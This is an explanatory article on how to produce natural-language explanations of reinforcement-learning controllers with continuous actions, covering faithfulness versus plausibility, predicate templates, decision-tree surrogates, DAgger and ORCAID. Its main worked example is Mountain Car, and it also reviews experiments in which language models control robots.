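# Natural-language explanations of reinforcement-learning agents in continuous control

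## Learned controllers and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and simulated machines. The trained controller is usually a neural network that repeatedly turns sensor readings into motor commands until the task ends, but outputs no reasons for those commands. A person who sees the machine do something odd can look up the network's inputs and outputs, but the learned weights in between mean nothing to a reader. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain such behavior. Some of their methods highlight parts of an image or draw decision trees. Others produce ordinary sentences, which people without technical training can read.

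### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is the agent and the world it acts on is the environment. At every step the agent receives a state, which describes the environment at that moment, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the learned function that maps the agent's observations to its actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

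Training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on these concepts, writes the discounted return of a trajectory as a sum in which each reward shrinks by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives after 80 steps counts for about 45. The return scores a run, though, and a user mostly asks about a single action. For that there is the action value, the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy ever after:

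Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

E stands for the average over random outcomes. Actions are hard to explain here partly because, under this definition, most of an action's value can come from rewards that arrive much later, after many other actions.

In Go or an Atari game, the agent picks from a finite list of moves. A robot's policy usually has a continuous action space, which means it outputs a vector of real numbers, such as one torque for each joint. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, cannot handle such a space because it has one output for each possible action, and as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, no network can have infinitely many outputs. Dividing each torque into a few levels does not help much. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where even three levels per joint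 produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations and allow only very crude movement. The paper's method instead trains one network to output the action directly and another to estimate Q.

Continuous-control agents are hard to explain in words because their actions, such as a torque of −0.37, don't already have names, as a discrete action like "jump" does. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) observe in *ORCAID* that much of the work on explanation has nevertheless dealt with discrete actions.

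### A car that drives the wrong way

Mountain Car, a standard test problem that goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990, is small enough to follow with a pocket calculator. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a documentation page for a library of practice environments, gives the exact rules of a version with continuous pushes. The state has two numbers, position and velocity. The action is one number between −1 (full throttle left) and 1 (full throttle right). The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, the flag stands at 0.45, and the run ends at the flag or after 999 steps. At each step:

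new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

Full throttle adds 0.0015 to the velocity, while gravity on the steepest stretch subtracts 0.0025. If the car starts from rest at −0.5 and keeps pushing right at full throttle, it stalls near −0.08, less than halfway to the flag. If it starts from rest at −0.7, farther from the flag, the same push carries it all the way up, so a good policy first drives away from the flag.

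The reward contains no trace of this trick. It pays 100 at the flag and charges 0.1 × push² at every step, so half throttle costs a quarter as much as full throttle. A car that never moves scores zero, and one that strains to the right for all 999 steps ends up near −100. A policy that backs up has found out by trial and error that doing so pays, and the only record of the discovery is in its weights. (A sister page, the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, documents the same car with three discrete actions. Several experiments on explanation used that easier version.)

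In an example run, the car starts at position −0.5 with a steady push of −0.8. After eight steps, it is at about −0.55 with a velocity of about −0.01. An observer asks why the car is still pushing left when the flag is behind it.

### Four things the observer might mean

Asking why an agent behaved as it did can mean asking about one action, a stretch of behaviour, or the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by which of these they explain. Users tend to start with the single action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) cites a finding by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that people ask "why" and "why not" more than any other question. Even about a single action, such as a push of −0.8, users may want to know different things.

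They may want to know what influenced it. A possible answer is "The car was already rolling left; if it had been rolling right at the same position, the controller would have pushed right." Someone can test this by feeding the network the same position with a different velocity. Inferring the influence from recorded runs is riskier because position and velocity change together as the car swings, so a method that uses only the records may attribute the push to the wrong one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, warns that users should not mistake an explanation that offers only correlations for a causal one.

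Or they may want to know what the push was meant to achieve: "It takes the car up the left slope, so that it comes back down fast enough to climb the right one." The word "meant" needs care because the network may contain nothing that resembles a plan. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) offers a modest reading, in which the answer describes the outcomes to expect if the agent takes this action and then follows its policy.

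The same paper treats "why this and not that" as a comparison between a fact (the action taken) and a foil (the action the user had in mind). For the car, an explanation might be "Had it pushed right from here, it would have stalled partway up the hill." This is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and *TREX* (2026) gives it as a standard way to explain a single decision. Three named actions leave only two foils, but a continuous push has infinitely many. A user could reasonably ask "why −0.8 and not −0.7?", which is about the size of the push, and the answer may lie in the throttle charge.

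A second difficulty with foils gets worse as control becomes finer. Swapping full left for full right during one step changes the velocity by only 0.003. The policy then resumes as before, so the two Q values will often be close, and comparing them explains very little. A foil that makes sense to the observer would be a sustained push to the right, but the usual form of question does not allow for that. *Why?* (2021) lets the user ask why the agent would take a given action in a given state, and finds the answer in a decision tree that sorts states into classes, one per action. With continuous actions, someone must first define those classes, for example by deciding whether a push of −0.8 counts as "hard left".

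Finally, the observer may want to know what the car does in general, rather than why it made this push. One answer is, "It pushes whichever way it is already rolling, and so swings higher until it clears the hill." *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as the optimal strategy for the car with discrete actions. A particular trained network may not follow it, so one has to check the network itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, for instance, reduced one continuous Mountain Car policy to two rules that drove as well as the original. Researchers call an answer about general behavior global and an answer about one decision local. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, argues that local answers leave users to piece together the strategy themselves.

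### A convincing reason that is false

Now suppose the observer gets this answer: "The car is backing away so that it does not reach the flag too fast and overshoot it."

This explanation sounds like careful driving, but it is wrong because the run ends when the car reaches the flag, however fast it is going, and the reward has no penalty for speed. Language models do give this explanation. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three of them the last four states and actions of a trained Mountain Car agent, in the version with three discrete actions, and asked them to judge a possible next action. All three tended to cite the risk of overshooting. The weakest, Llama3-8b, misunderstood the task in 30 of 50 steps and never mentioned that the car must go left to gather momentum. GPT-3.5 made that kind of mistake 9 times and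 often did mention momentum. The researchers guessed that the models fell back on common sense about cars, which does not fit this task. That guess is still useful, although the models are old and their error rates are out of date.

(The same experiments suggest that continuous actions make matters harder, though by how much is difficult to say. GPT-3.5 predicted the car's next action correctly about 81% of the time. For a pendulum with a continuous torque it reached 57% at best, where an answer counted as correct if it fell in the right tenth of the range. Guessing would score one in three on the car and about one in ten on the pendulum, so part of the drop comes from the finer target.)

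The overshoot sentence helps distinguish three properties that people easily confuse. One is plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true, and the overshoot sentence is plausible. Another is faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects the process that produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and called a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because the reader acts on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given for it.

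Fidelity is narrower. It measures how closely the actions of a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model trained to copy the policy, match the policy's own. Matches can be counted when actions are discrete, but continuous actions require a measure of distance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error between the surrogate's action and the policy's. A sentence doesn't output actions, so it has no fidelity until someone turns it into a rule. For example, the overshoot story could become "push left when close to the flag and fast, otherwise push right". When the car is at −0.55, far from the flag and slow, this rule pushes right while the policy pushes left at 0.8. The rule's fidelity is poor here, which shows that the story misdescribes the policy.

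Good fidelity would not have proved the story true, because two different computations can produce the same pushes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the opposite assumption, that models which make the same predictions also reason the same way. An explanation can also be right about the task but wrong about the network. The sentence about gathering speed on the left slope is correct physics, but the network may respond only to the sign of the velocity. An engineer who accepts the momentum story is checking it against what a sensible controller should do. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human ratings kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, and want faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged as yes or no.

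### Where the words come from

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished policy. The alternative is a policy that produces its own words, such as a controller built on a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts.

An explanation of the second kind may be true, but it needs testing like any other, even though the words come from the same network as the movement. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *From Plausible to Actionable*, which discusses language models that explain their own answers. Such a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to the workings behind either, so the explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. Asking for the explanation can also change the answer, and people often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.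 Jacovi and Goldberg also call for testing policies whose form is supposed to make them readable, such as decision trees, because "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it.

Post-hoc methods have the opposite weakness, because the writer of the explanation may know very little about the policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that the writer sees only states and actions. They tested their method on agents with named moves in grid worlds and Pacman. They train a decision tree to copy the agent, then put into words the chain of conditions that leads to the action in question. A language model writes the explanation from this chain. The chain is meant to limit hallucination, meaning statements that the evidence given to the model does not support. In their user studies, lay readers struggled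 to spot such statements by themselves.

Methods differ in the order of the work and in who does it, but they all involve the same four tasks. One is to describe the behaviour, which for the car means deciding that −0.8 is "hard" and −0.01 is "slowly". Another is to gather evidence about the cause, for example by changing the velocity reading, simulating a push to the right, or finding a rule that copies the policy. A template, a person or a language model also has to write the text, and someone has to check each claim in it against the policy and the task. A reader who knows about cars would probably accept the overshoot sentence, but checking what happens at 0.45 shows that it is wrong.

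## Turning continuous states and movements into words

Three numbers describe each step of Mountain Car: a position, a velocity and a push. Most machines need far more. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo, is one of the standard tasks for comparing learning algorithms, and *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that purpose. Its state has 17 numbers: eight for the height and tilt of the body and the angles of six joints, and nine for speeds. Its action has six numbers, a torque between −1 and 1 for each thigh, shin and foot. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, so 50 seconds of running produce 1,000 × (17 + 6) = 23,000 numbers.

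One way to start explaining the run is to name the actions. If each torque is classed as negative, near zero or positive, the combinations multiply as they did for the seven-jointed arm, so six torques have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and each needs a label. Five levels would give 5⁶ = 15,625 labels, more than fifteen times the number of actions in the episode. Each label also has six phrases, one per joint, so a thousand of them would be tedious to read. Yet if three levels divide the range evenly, torques of 0.34 and 1 both count as "positive", though the second is about three times as strong.

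States are harder to put into words than movements. Even if each of the 17 state numbers is described only as "high" or "low", there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible descriptions, and a single episode can visit fewer than 1% of them. Any method that describes an episode in words has to leave out most of the detail, so the choice of what to leave out matters.

### Yes-or-no tests

The simplest tool is the predicate, a test that turns a number into a word. Hayes and Shah (*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, 2017) used predicates in a system that answers people's questions about a robot they work with. Each predicate in the system is a true-or-false test on the state, with a phrase attached. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, compares these predicates to those of STRIPS, a classic language for automated planning. Users ask questions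 in fixed forms, such as "When do you do ___?" or "Why didn't you do ___?" The system handled controllers made of hand-written conditions and learned ones, including neural networks.

Mountain Car, which has three discrete actions, illustrates how an answer is produced. This example uses three predicates: the car is left of the valley floor, the car is rolling left, and the car is fast. The agent pushes left whenever the car is rolling left, and a user asks, "When do you push left?"

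1. The program collects all recorded states in which the agent pushed left.
2. It runs the three tests on each state. Four different descriptions turn up: left of the floor, rolling left, fast; left of the floor, rolling left, slow; right of the floor, rolling left, fast; and right of the floor, rolling left, slow.
3. It merges descriptions that differ in only one answer, and drops that answer. The first two become "left of the floor, rolling left" and the last two become "right of the floor, rolling left". These two also differ in only one answer, so they merge into "rolling left".
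4. A template turns the result into a sentence: "I push left when I am rolling left."

The third step merges the descriptions by Boolean minimisation. Hayes and Shah's system does this with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which finds a short formula that covers exactly the original descriptions, so this step loses none of the information the predicates kept.

That exactness takes a lot of computation. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth in computation as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates. This is 9 for the three predicates above and about 7.6 million for HalfCheetah with one predicate for each of its 17 state numbers. If each state number needs three predicates, for "low", "medium" and "high", n is 51 and the figure is about 4 × 10²², which is far too much computation for a system that has to answer a person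 standing next to a robot.

Exactness also makes the method fragile, because a description that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. Terra and colleagues ran the 2017 method on two tasks with discrete actions: Mountain Car, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They gave each feature two levels and got no explanation for either task. Mountain Car has two features, so only four descriptions are possible. If the agent has pushed left at least once under each, the merging removes every condition, leaving only the statement that the agent may push left at any time.

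When actions are continuous, someone must also sort the pushes into named classes before anyone can usefully ask about them, because a question like "When do you apply a push of −0.37?" might match one recorded step or none.

### Where "slow" ends

Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and a badly placed one makes every later step less reliable. An expert can set them by hand, or a program can use the median of the recorded values. But if many readings lie close to the median, nearly identical states get opposite descriptions.

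Terra and colleagues derive the thresholds from the agent's actions. For each feature, they train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, then use the tree's cuts as thresholds. Training places each cut so that each side is as close as possible to a single action. If a Mountain Car agent nearly always pushes left at negative velocities and right at positive ones, the cut lands near zero, regardless of the median velocity.

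Choosing a word's threshold to fit the agent's actions can give the word an unusual meaning. One of their test problems is a simulated mobile network of seven base stations, in which the agent tilts each antenna one degree up, one degree down or not at all. In their example, an expert calls the signal quality high when it is above 13 decibels, but a threshold of 10 better separates the agent's actions. If the program adopts 10, "high" describes the agent more accurately, but an engineer who reads it will think of 13 unless the explanation includes the number.

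(Looking at features one at a time has a cost too. If the velocity at which an agent changes direction depends on the car's position, no single cut on velocity will capture that.)

The rest of the method replaces the exact formula with a summary of what usually happens. Each feature can have more than two levels, which the program codes as evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1, so five levels become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This spacing puts "very low" closer to "low" than to "high", as the next step, K-means clustering, groups records by distance. Within each group, the program keeps the most common descriptions until they cover a set share of the group, which was 70% in most of the later tests. It then keeps only the features on which all of those descriptions agree. Computation grows linearly with the number of predicates rather than exponentially.

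The text comes from a template that joins the features within a group with "and", joins the groups with "or", and combines neighbouring levels into phrases such as "below Medium". For the antennas, the answer to "When will you uptilt?" starts with a group in which throughput is low and signal strength and quality are low to medium. It lists that group's frequency as 19.31%.

The language model in this system only turns the user's question into a database query. Terra and colleagues kept it away from the numbers partly to save computation and partly because they regard language models as tools for text. When they asked DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to put the filtered data into words, the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. That result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can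 write a program to summarise a table instead of reading it row by row. Their other reason holds up better. Keeping the language model away from the numbers makes the process easier to inspect, and a template can only print conditions that the program found in the records.

All their agents were deep Q-networks with discrete actions, which the trees need because they sort records by action. A regression tree, which predicts a number, could handle a continuous push. It is less clear how to handle HalfCheetah's six torques, since the best cut for the thigh may be a poor one for the foot, and "fast" would then mean something different for each joint.

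### Two pushes under one description

Even well-placed thresholds can give the same description to states in which the agent takes opposite actions. For example, three tests could describe the Mountain Car with continuous pushes: whether it is left of the valley floor (position below −0.52), rolling left (velocity below 0), and slow (speed under 0.02). The first row below comes from the earlier example run. The second is an invented moment near the top of the backward swing, from a policy that starts pushing right just before the car turns around.

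| Position | Velocity | Push | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | −0.010 | −0.8 | left of the floor, rolling left, slow |
| −0.90 | −0.004 | +0.6 | left of the floor, rolling left, slow |

A user who asks when the controller pushes left will get the same answer as one who asks when it pushes right: "when the car is left of the valley floor and rolling slowly left". Both answers are true to the records, but together they are useless because they don't distinguish the situations in which the controller pushes left from those in which it pushes right.

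Terra and colleagues call such cases duplicated conditions. Across their four test problems, increasing the levels per feature from two to seven reduced the average number of duplicates from 2.9 to 0.3, but lengthened the explanations from about 15 conditions to about 21. Their program can also repair thresholds. It trains a new tree on only the records that share the duplicated description, then tries moving the nearest existing threshold to where the new tree splits. In the example, this could shift the position threshold from −0.52 to about −0.7. The two pushes would then have different descriptions, but "left" would no longer mean left of the valley floor.

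Splitting the states into small enough regions can in principle leave one action under each description when actions are discrete, but generally not when they are continuous, because a smooth policy gives a slightly different push at every point in a region. It therefore matters how much the pushes described by one word differ. Pushes of −0.3 and −0.8 are both "left", but the second changes the velocity by 0.0012 per step, compared with 0.00045 for the first, and incurs about seven times the reward penalty. A template could print the range along with the word, as in "pushes left, at 0.3 to 0.8 of full throttle". A wide range would at least show the reader that the description covers quite different pushes.

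### Captions, segments and manoeuvres

Lists of conditions also leave out the order in which things happen. Suppose HalfCheetah's back thigh repeatedly pushes hard for two steps and rests for two. The front thigh might do the same in time with it, or push while the back one rests. These two gaits differ in how the joints are coordinated, but each thigh pushes hard half the time in both, so a summary that treats the joints separately will describe both gaits in identical words.

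A captioning function, a small program that takes a state and an action and returns a sentence, can keep some of this information. Its author can combine as many numbers as the sentence needs. For HalfCheetah, the function could use the body's height and tilt and the three back joints to work out whether the back foot is near the ground. It could then return "The back foot is down and the body leans forward, at 4.1 metres per second." The author can preserve magnitudes by including figures like this speed. SySLLM, a method for summarising whole policies, gives a language model captions of this kind. The language model can only guess at anything the captions leave out. A caption for one step also contains no information about timing unless the function looks at the steps before and after.

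Captions about torques need particular care because a torque isn't a movement. The same torque at the thigh swings the leg when the foot is in the air and helps drive the body along when the foot is on the ground. If the thigh is already turning the other way, the torque may only slow it down. "The back leg kicks" therefore describes the states that follow the torque, and a function should not produce that caption from the torque alone.

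Another approach is to cut the movement into segments and name them. In Mountain Car, an obvious place to cut is where the velocity changes sign, which produces segments like "backs up the left slope" and "crosses the valley and climbs". In HalfCheetah, a program could cut each time the back foot lands and call each segment a stride. If a stride takes ten steps, the word "stride" replaces 60 torque values. A program can also cut where the pattern of the signals changes, or group short stretches that resemble each other, but a person or a model then has to examine and name each group.

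Dividing a movement into named segments preserves the order of events but loses the timing within each segment. Strides with an early or late push get the same name, as do weak and strong strides. Segmenting each joint's signal separately also loses the coordination between joints. Segmenting all the joints at the same moments and describing them together preserves it better.

Whether a segment's name describes the controller as well as the movement depends on how the controller works. Some controllers have an upper network that selects a skill, such as walking or turning, and a lower network that produces the torques for it. In these, a skill's name can refer to the upper network's selection. A policy that maps each state directly to six torques has no such selection step. "It has finished one stride and is starting the next" may describe its movement well, but nothing in the network need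 correspond to a stride.

A meta-action is a still larger unit, a named manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right" that stands for several seconds of steering, throttle and brake. Passengers talk about driving in these terms, so questions like "Why did you yield?" are easy to ask. But two cars might both approach a junction at 50 kilometres per hour and stop in very different ways. One brakes over 50 metres, at about 1.9 metres per second squared. The other brakes over 15 metres, at about 6.4 metres per second squared, which would throw its passengers against their seat belts. "Yield" describes both stops, so it leaves out the late braking that a passenger in the second car might ask about.

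Tests of robot control offer a little evidence of how much a menu of named motions can leave out, although they did not involve explanations. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot. The language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of tries on the simpler test when it chose among predefined motions from text descriptions, and in 90% on a harder test when it controlled the robot from what it saw. The two approaches differed in more than the menu, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the menu left out.

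### Language models and motor commands

Giving a language model the raw log, without first turning states and movements into words, would save a great deal of work. Whether this can succeed depends partly on how well language models handle low-level commands. Most of the recent evidence is indirect, because it comes from experiments that test how well models control machines, not how well they explain what machines do.

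Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, had Gemini 3 Pro write controllers in Python. Their method, PromptPO, gives the model the state variables, the action variables and the reward function, but not the environment's dynamics. In the main tests, the model wrote ten candidate programs per round. PromptPO ran each one in the environment and returned the best to the model with its score. The model then wrote a short comment on how that program compared with earlier attempts and began another round.

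The six MuJoCo tasks all have continuous actions, and PromptPO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on four of them, including HalfCheetah. It did about as well on Swimmer after many more trials, and needed far fewer trials on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. It did much better on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm: pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, and picking up and placing an object. These actions are also continuous, but they set how far the hand should move and what the gripper's fingers should do. PromptPO needed fewer trials than reinforcement learning on all four tasks and produced a better controller for picking and placing.

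Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that the model can reason in language about where a hand should go, but not about fine-grained torques. This is plausible, because "move the hand two centimetres towards the handle" is close to ordinary language, while "0.4 at the back shin" means little unless you know what the rest of the body is doing. But Swimmer and Reacher take torques too, so torques can't be the whole explanation. In all the robot tasks the model wrote proportional controllers, whose commands are proportional to the distance between something's current position and its target. These suit a hand reaching for a handle, but a running leg has no single target position, so some of the failure may come from the kind of program the model chose. Continuous actions were not an obstacle in themselves, since PromptPO beat its reinforcement-learning baseline at setting the accelerations of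 self-driving cars as they merged onto a highway.

Using hand commands doesn't guarantee success either. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models move a simulated arm with seven-number hand commands, one movement at a time. The models had to locate objects from camera images and force readings, and the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. PromptPO's programs instead used state variables, and the model had a description of each one. For explaining a movement, this difference matters as much as the choice of action space, because a model needs the handle's position to describe the hand as moving towards it.

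Berman and colleagues also tested models on legged robots at several levels of control. They paused the simulator between commands, because direct control of the joints would need about 83 commands per second and the models produced fewer than one. Even with the pauses, no model got the Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor. With a four-legged robot, the models did better when they sent forward, sideways and turning speeds to a trained walking policy that controlled the joints. They could then find their way through simple environments.

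By November the same humanoid seemed much easier to control. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each task, a model practised for five episodes, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano and adding on an abacus, but no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

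How much this result reveals about torque control depends on which commands the models sent. The models wrote and ran code, and Artificial Analysis describes them as directly controlling the humanoid. "Directly" could mean that the code set torques, set target angles for the joints, or called a pretrained walking controller. Only setting torques would contradict PromptPO's failure on HalfCheetah. There is some reason to doubt that the code set torques, at least for walking. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode, four months after Berman and colleagues concluded that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Newer models probably account for part of the change, but a perfect record for all of them looks more like the result of using a pretrained controller.

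A model that explains a finished run has an advantage over one that controls a robot, because its input includes what each torque led to. It could also write code to measure the run instead of reading the 23,000 numbers. Lu and colleagues' pendulum test comes closer to testing how well a model understands a finished run. Until someone repeats it with a current model, it is safer to compute the foot contacts, speeds and distances first and have the model describe them.

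## Explaining an action through an approximate set of rules

One way to look for the reason a controller pushed left is to approximate its policy network with a small set of rules that people can read. The network returns an action for any state, so a program can collect thousands of examples and train the rules to reproduce them. Researchers call this process distillation and the resulting rules a surrogate model. If the surrogate behaves like the network, the rule that covers a given state offers a candidate reason for the action there.

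### Copying a policy

The simplest approach is to record the policy and fit the rules to the recording. The rules often fail once they control the agent. Suppose that in the Mountain Car recording, the car always backs up to a position of about −0.9 before it turns round, but the rules push slightly too gently and it turns round at −0.8. The recording has no example of a car at rest at −0.8, so the next push is a guess. A bad guess takes the car to a state even less like the recording, and the small error grows until the car follows a different path from the recorded one.

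DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a standard remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It collects examples from the places where the surrogate ends up:

1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Fit the surrogate to them.
3. Let the surrogate drive, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the policy would have done in each of those states.
5. Add these pairs to the examples, fit the surrogate again, and repeat until it stops improving.

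The fourth step needs a working copy of the policy, because a log doesn't show what the policy would have done in states it never visited. This qualifies the claim that such methods need only observed behaviour. The first version of the method, in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), fitted a decision tree to recorded runs, which required only a log. Two months later, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) switched to DAgger, which requires running the network on new states, though not access to its weights.

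How much the extra rounds help depends on the task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared results with and without them on two tasks with continuous actions. On Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through fluid by bending, a surrogate of the same depth earned 90% of the policy's reward with the extra rounds and 72% without. On a pendulum, it earned 92% with or without them.

### From a branch of a tree to a sentence

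A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For any state, a program can follow the answers from the top of the tree to the bottom and record the conditions along the way. Zhang and colleagues use a template to turn each condition on this path into a short phrase, then put the phrases and the action into a prompt for a language model, which writes the explanation. The rest of the prompt is the same for every question. It describes the task, explains what the conditions mean, warns that the agent may not be acting sensibly, and gives three sample explanations by a human expert.

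The main test is a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms. A medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims. Both have discrete actions and can either move to a neighbouring room or do their job in the room they are in.

A path can be long even in this small world. In one sample explanation, the engineer moves east to room (1, 2), and the path has 32 conditions. Most of them only rule something out, such as the engineer being in room (3, 0). The expert's explanation relies mainly on one condition, that room (2, 2) contains rubble, and suggests that the engineer is on its way to clear it. The expert had to infer this purpose because the tree contains only conditions, and the language model must do the same.

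Conditions missing from the path can also help explain the action. If the path checks which rooms the agents have explored but never checks for rubble, the agent is probably exploring and ignoring the rubble. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, because the tree only approximates the agent's behavior. In a conversation that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 said that the observation might have missed the victim or that the medic might have ignored it, but didn't mention that the tree might be a poor copy of the medic.

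In search and rescue, the trees chose the same action as the agent between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, another grid world. Zhang and colleagues avoid the worst errors by explaining an action only when the tree agrees with it, which leaves about a quarter of the BabyAI agent's actions unexplained. With continuous actions, the tree and the policy would almost never agree exactly, so the method would need a threshold for how close their actions must be to count as agreement.

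A human expert graded GPT-4's explanations for correctness. The agents were hand-written programs, so their real goals were known. "Search" agents explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, while "rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them. Each score came from 20 explanations, ten for the medic and ten for the engineer.

The most informative states were ambiguous ones, in which both kinds of agent would make the same move now but different moves next. For Search agents, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 90% of explanations when the prompt included the path, but in none when it contained raw state-action pairs instead or no evidence of the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 defaulted to rescuing people as the goal of an agent in a rescue task. This default was correct for Rescue agents, so it could produce the higher scores there without the path, which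 were 60% with raw pairs and 70% with no evidence.

The gap between 18 correct answers and none is too large to attribute to the small sample of 20, but the 90% success rate is only for naming the strategy. GPT-4 identified the kind of thing the agent was heading for in 80% of the same explanations, and the exact place in only 35%. The prompt also included a sample explanation for each strategy, so it already contained the possible answers.

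The comparison also put the raw pairs at a disadvantage, because only five of them fitted into GPT-4's prompt in the first version of the method. Current models can read far more text and can write code to analyse it, so the score of zero is weak evidence of how they would do with a full log. The graded scores in the 2025 paper already appear in Zhang and colleagues' November 2023 paper, so they measure a model that is three years old.

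The path was sometimes the worse kind of evidence. When a Search agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 named the exact goal 70% of the time with the path and 95% with raw pairs. The weakest result came from a further test, in which GPT-4 had to use its explanation to predict the agent's next action. For Rescue agents one step from their goal, it was right 40% of the time with the path and 75% with raw pairs. Zhang and colleagues put this down to how local the path is. It holds the conditions behind the current action, and if that action completes the goal, they give little indication of what comes next. (People who took part in a separate study did predict the agents' moves better with these explanations than without any.)

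A path through a decision tree can therefore correct a language model's assumptions about what an agent is trying to do, at least when the agent's actions and conditions already have names. Zhang and colleagues doubt the method would extend to fine control. They expect it to work better for explanations like "the robot went to the kitchen" than for descriptions of a series of velocity commands.

### Rules that output numbers

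An ordinary decision tree copies continuous actions badly because each of its endpoints, or leaves, holds one fixed number. To approximate a push that rises smoothly from 0.3 to 0.8, the tree needs a new leaf for every small step. Each split in the tree also uses only one variable, so when the choice between left and right depends on position and velocity together, the tree can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase.

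ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, changes both parts. Each question tests a weighted sum of several variables, so a boundary can slant. Each leaf holds a linear formula for every number in the action, so the action can vary smoothly within a region. The method builds its rules as follows:

1. It runs the policy, scales the continuous state variables to lie between 0 and 1, and groups the visited states into clusters. It then samples new states near the cluster centres and looks up the policy's action in each. The clusters stop the places where the policy spends most of its time from dominating the examples.
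2. It fits one set of formulas to all the examples. If the error is too large, it searches for a flat boundary (a line for two variables, a hyperplane for many) that splits the examples into two groups with their own formulas. It tries many random boundaries, refines the best one if necessary, and repeats the process on each side.
3. It drops variables that barely affect a formula, and merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both almost as well as two. It simplifies the merged conditions with the same Quine-McCluskey algorithm that Hayes and Shah used.
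4. It repeats the process with DAgger, adding only states in which the surrogate and the policy disagree strongly. On Mountain Car, the two pushes have to differ by more than 1, which is half the full range.

The score for a possible boundary is the average error on its two sides, weighted by the number of examples on each:

error = (n_left / n) × MSE_left + (n_right / n) × MSE_right

MSE is the mean squared error of the formulas on that side.

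The drawback of slanted boundaries is that they are hard to name. For example, one test in ORCAID's model of a pendulum is whether 0.24 × the sideways position of its free end + 0.97 × angular velocity is at least 0.60, with both variables scaled. No everyday word describes this sum. The test is roughly about which way the pendulum is turning, because velocity has four times the weight, but the velocity cut-off shifts with the sideways position.

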